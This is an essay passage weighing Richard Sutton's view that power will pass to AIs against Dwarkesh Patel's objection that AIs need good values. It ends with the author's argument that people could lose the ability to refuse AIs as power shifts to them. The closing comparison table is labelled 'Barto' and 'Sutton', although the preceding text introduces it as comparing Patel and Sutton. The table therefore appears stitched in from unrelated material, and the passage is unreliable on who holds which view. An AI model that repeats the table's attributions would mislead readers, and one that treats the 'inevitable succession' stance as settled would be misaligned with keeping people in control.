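### Patel's objection and Sutton's answer

Patel accepted all four predictions but didn't share Sutton's comfort with them. Sutton had suggested that we could choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He also argued that a Russian tired of the tsar would have been unwise to support any revolution without asking what kind of change it would bring. He thought people should treat AI as good parents treat their children. Such parents don't plan their children's whole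 lives, but they make sure the children are honest and refuse to do harm.

Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over governments or atom bombs. That's true, but it's a poor reason to accept having even less. He also asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, and said that this doesn't stop parents from teaching their children to be honest. Sutton's better point was that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because people who want different futures will end up in conflict. He agreed that we should try to make the future good, and said that change should be voluntary, not imposed.

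In Shanghai, Sutton called his alternative "decentralized cooperation". He said it could help both people and AI flourish and would be more robust than a common purpose. The idea is appealing because it would prevent any one company or government from choosing the values of every powerful AI.

Sutton's view of cooperation is hard to reconcile with his prediction about power. Cooperation protects the weaker side only while that side can refuse a bad deal. If power flows to the most intelligent agents, people will gradually lose the ability to refuse, and their safety will depend on what the AIs value. That brings back Patel's question about what values to give them. It's also hard to call a change voluntary if it is inevitable. Sutton could say that people will agree to hand over each task because AI does it better, but they could agree to each of these changes without agreeing to the overall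 result.

When his Sequoia hosts asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, Sutton said "I don't think that's true at all." He predicted a more exciting world for humans but didn't say what would keep them relevant.

Here is how the two men's stated views compare:

| Question | Barto | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Release practice | Companies release software without safeguards | Nothing quoted on safeguards; blames gullible users for believing chatbots' errors |
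| Reward design | Needs care; several rewards may work better than one | One reward can express any goal; nothing quoted on badly chosen rewards |
| Threat to humanity | Fears overblown, according to Axios, but caution needed | Fears overblown, though they may help to get the public's attention |
| Human-level AI as a goal | Sees no use in it | Works towards it; in 2025 gave it an even chance by 2040 |
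| Succession | Nothing quoted | Inevitable, and people should embrace it |
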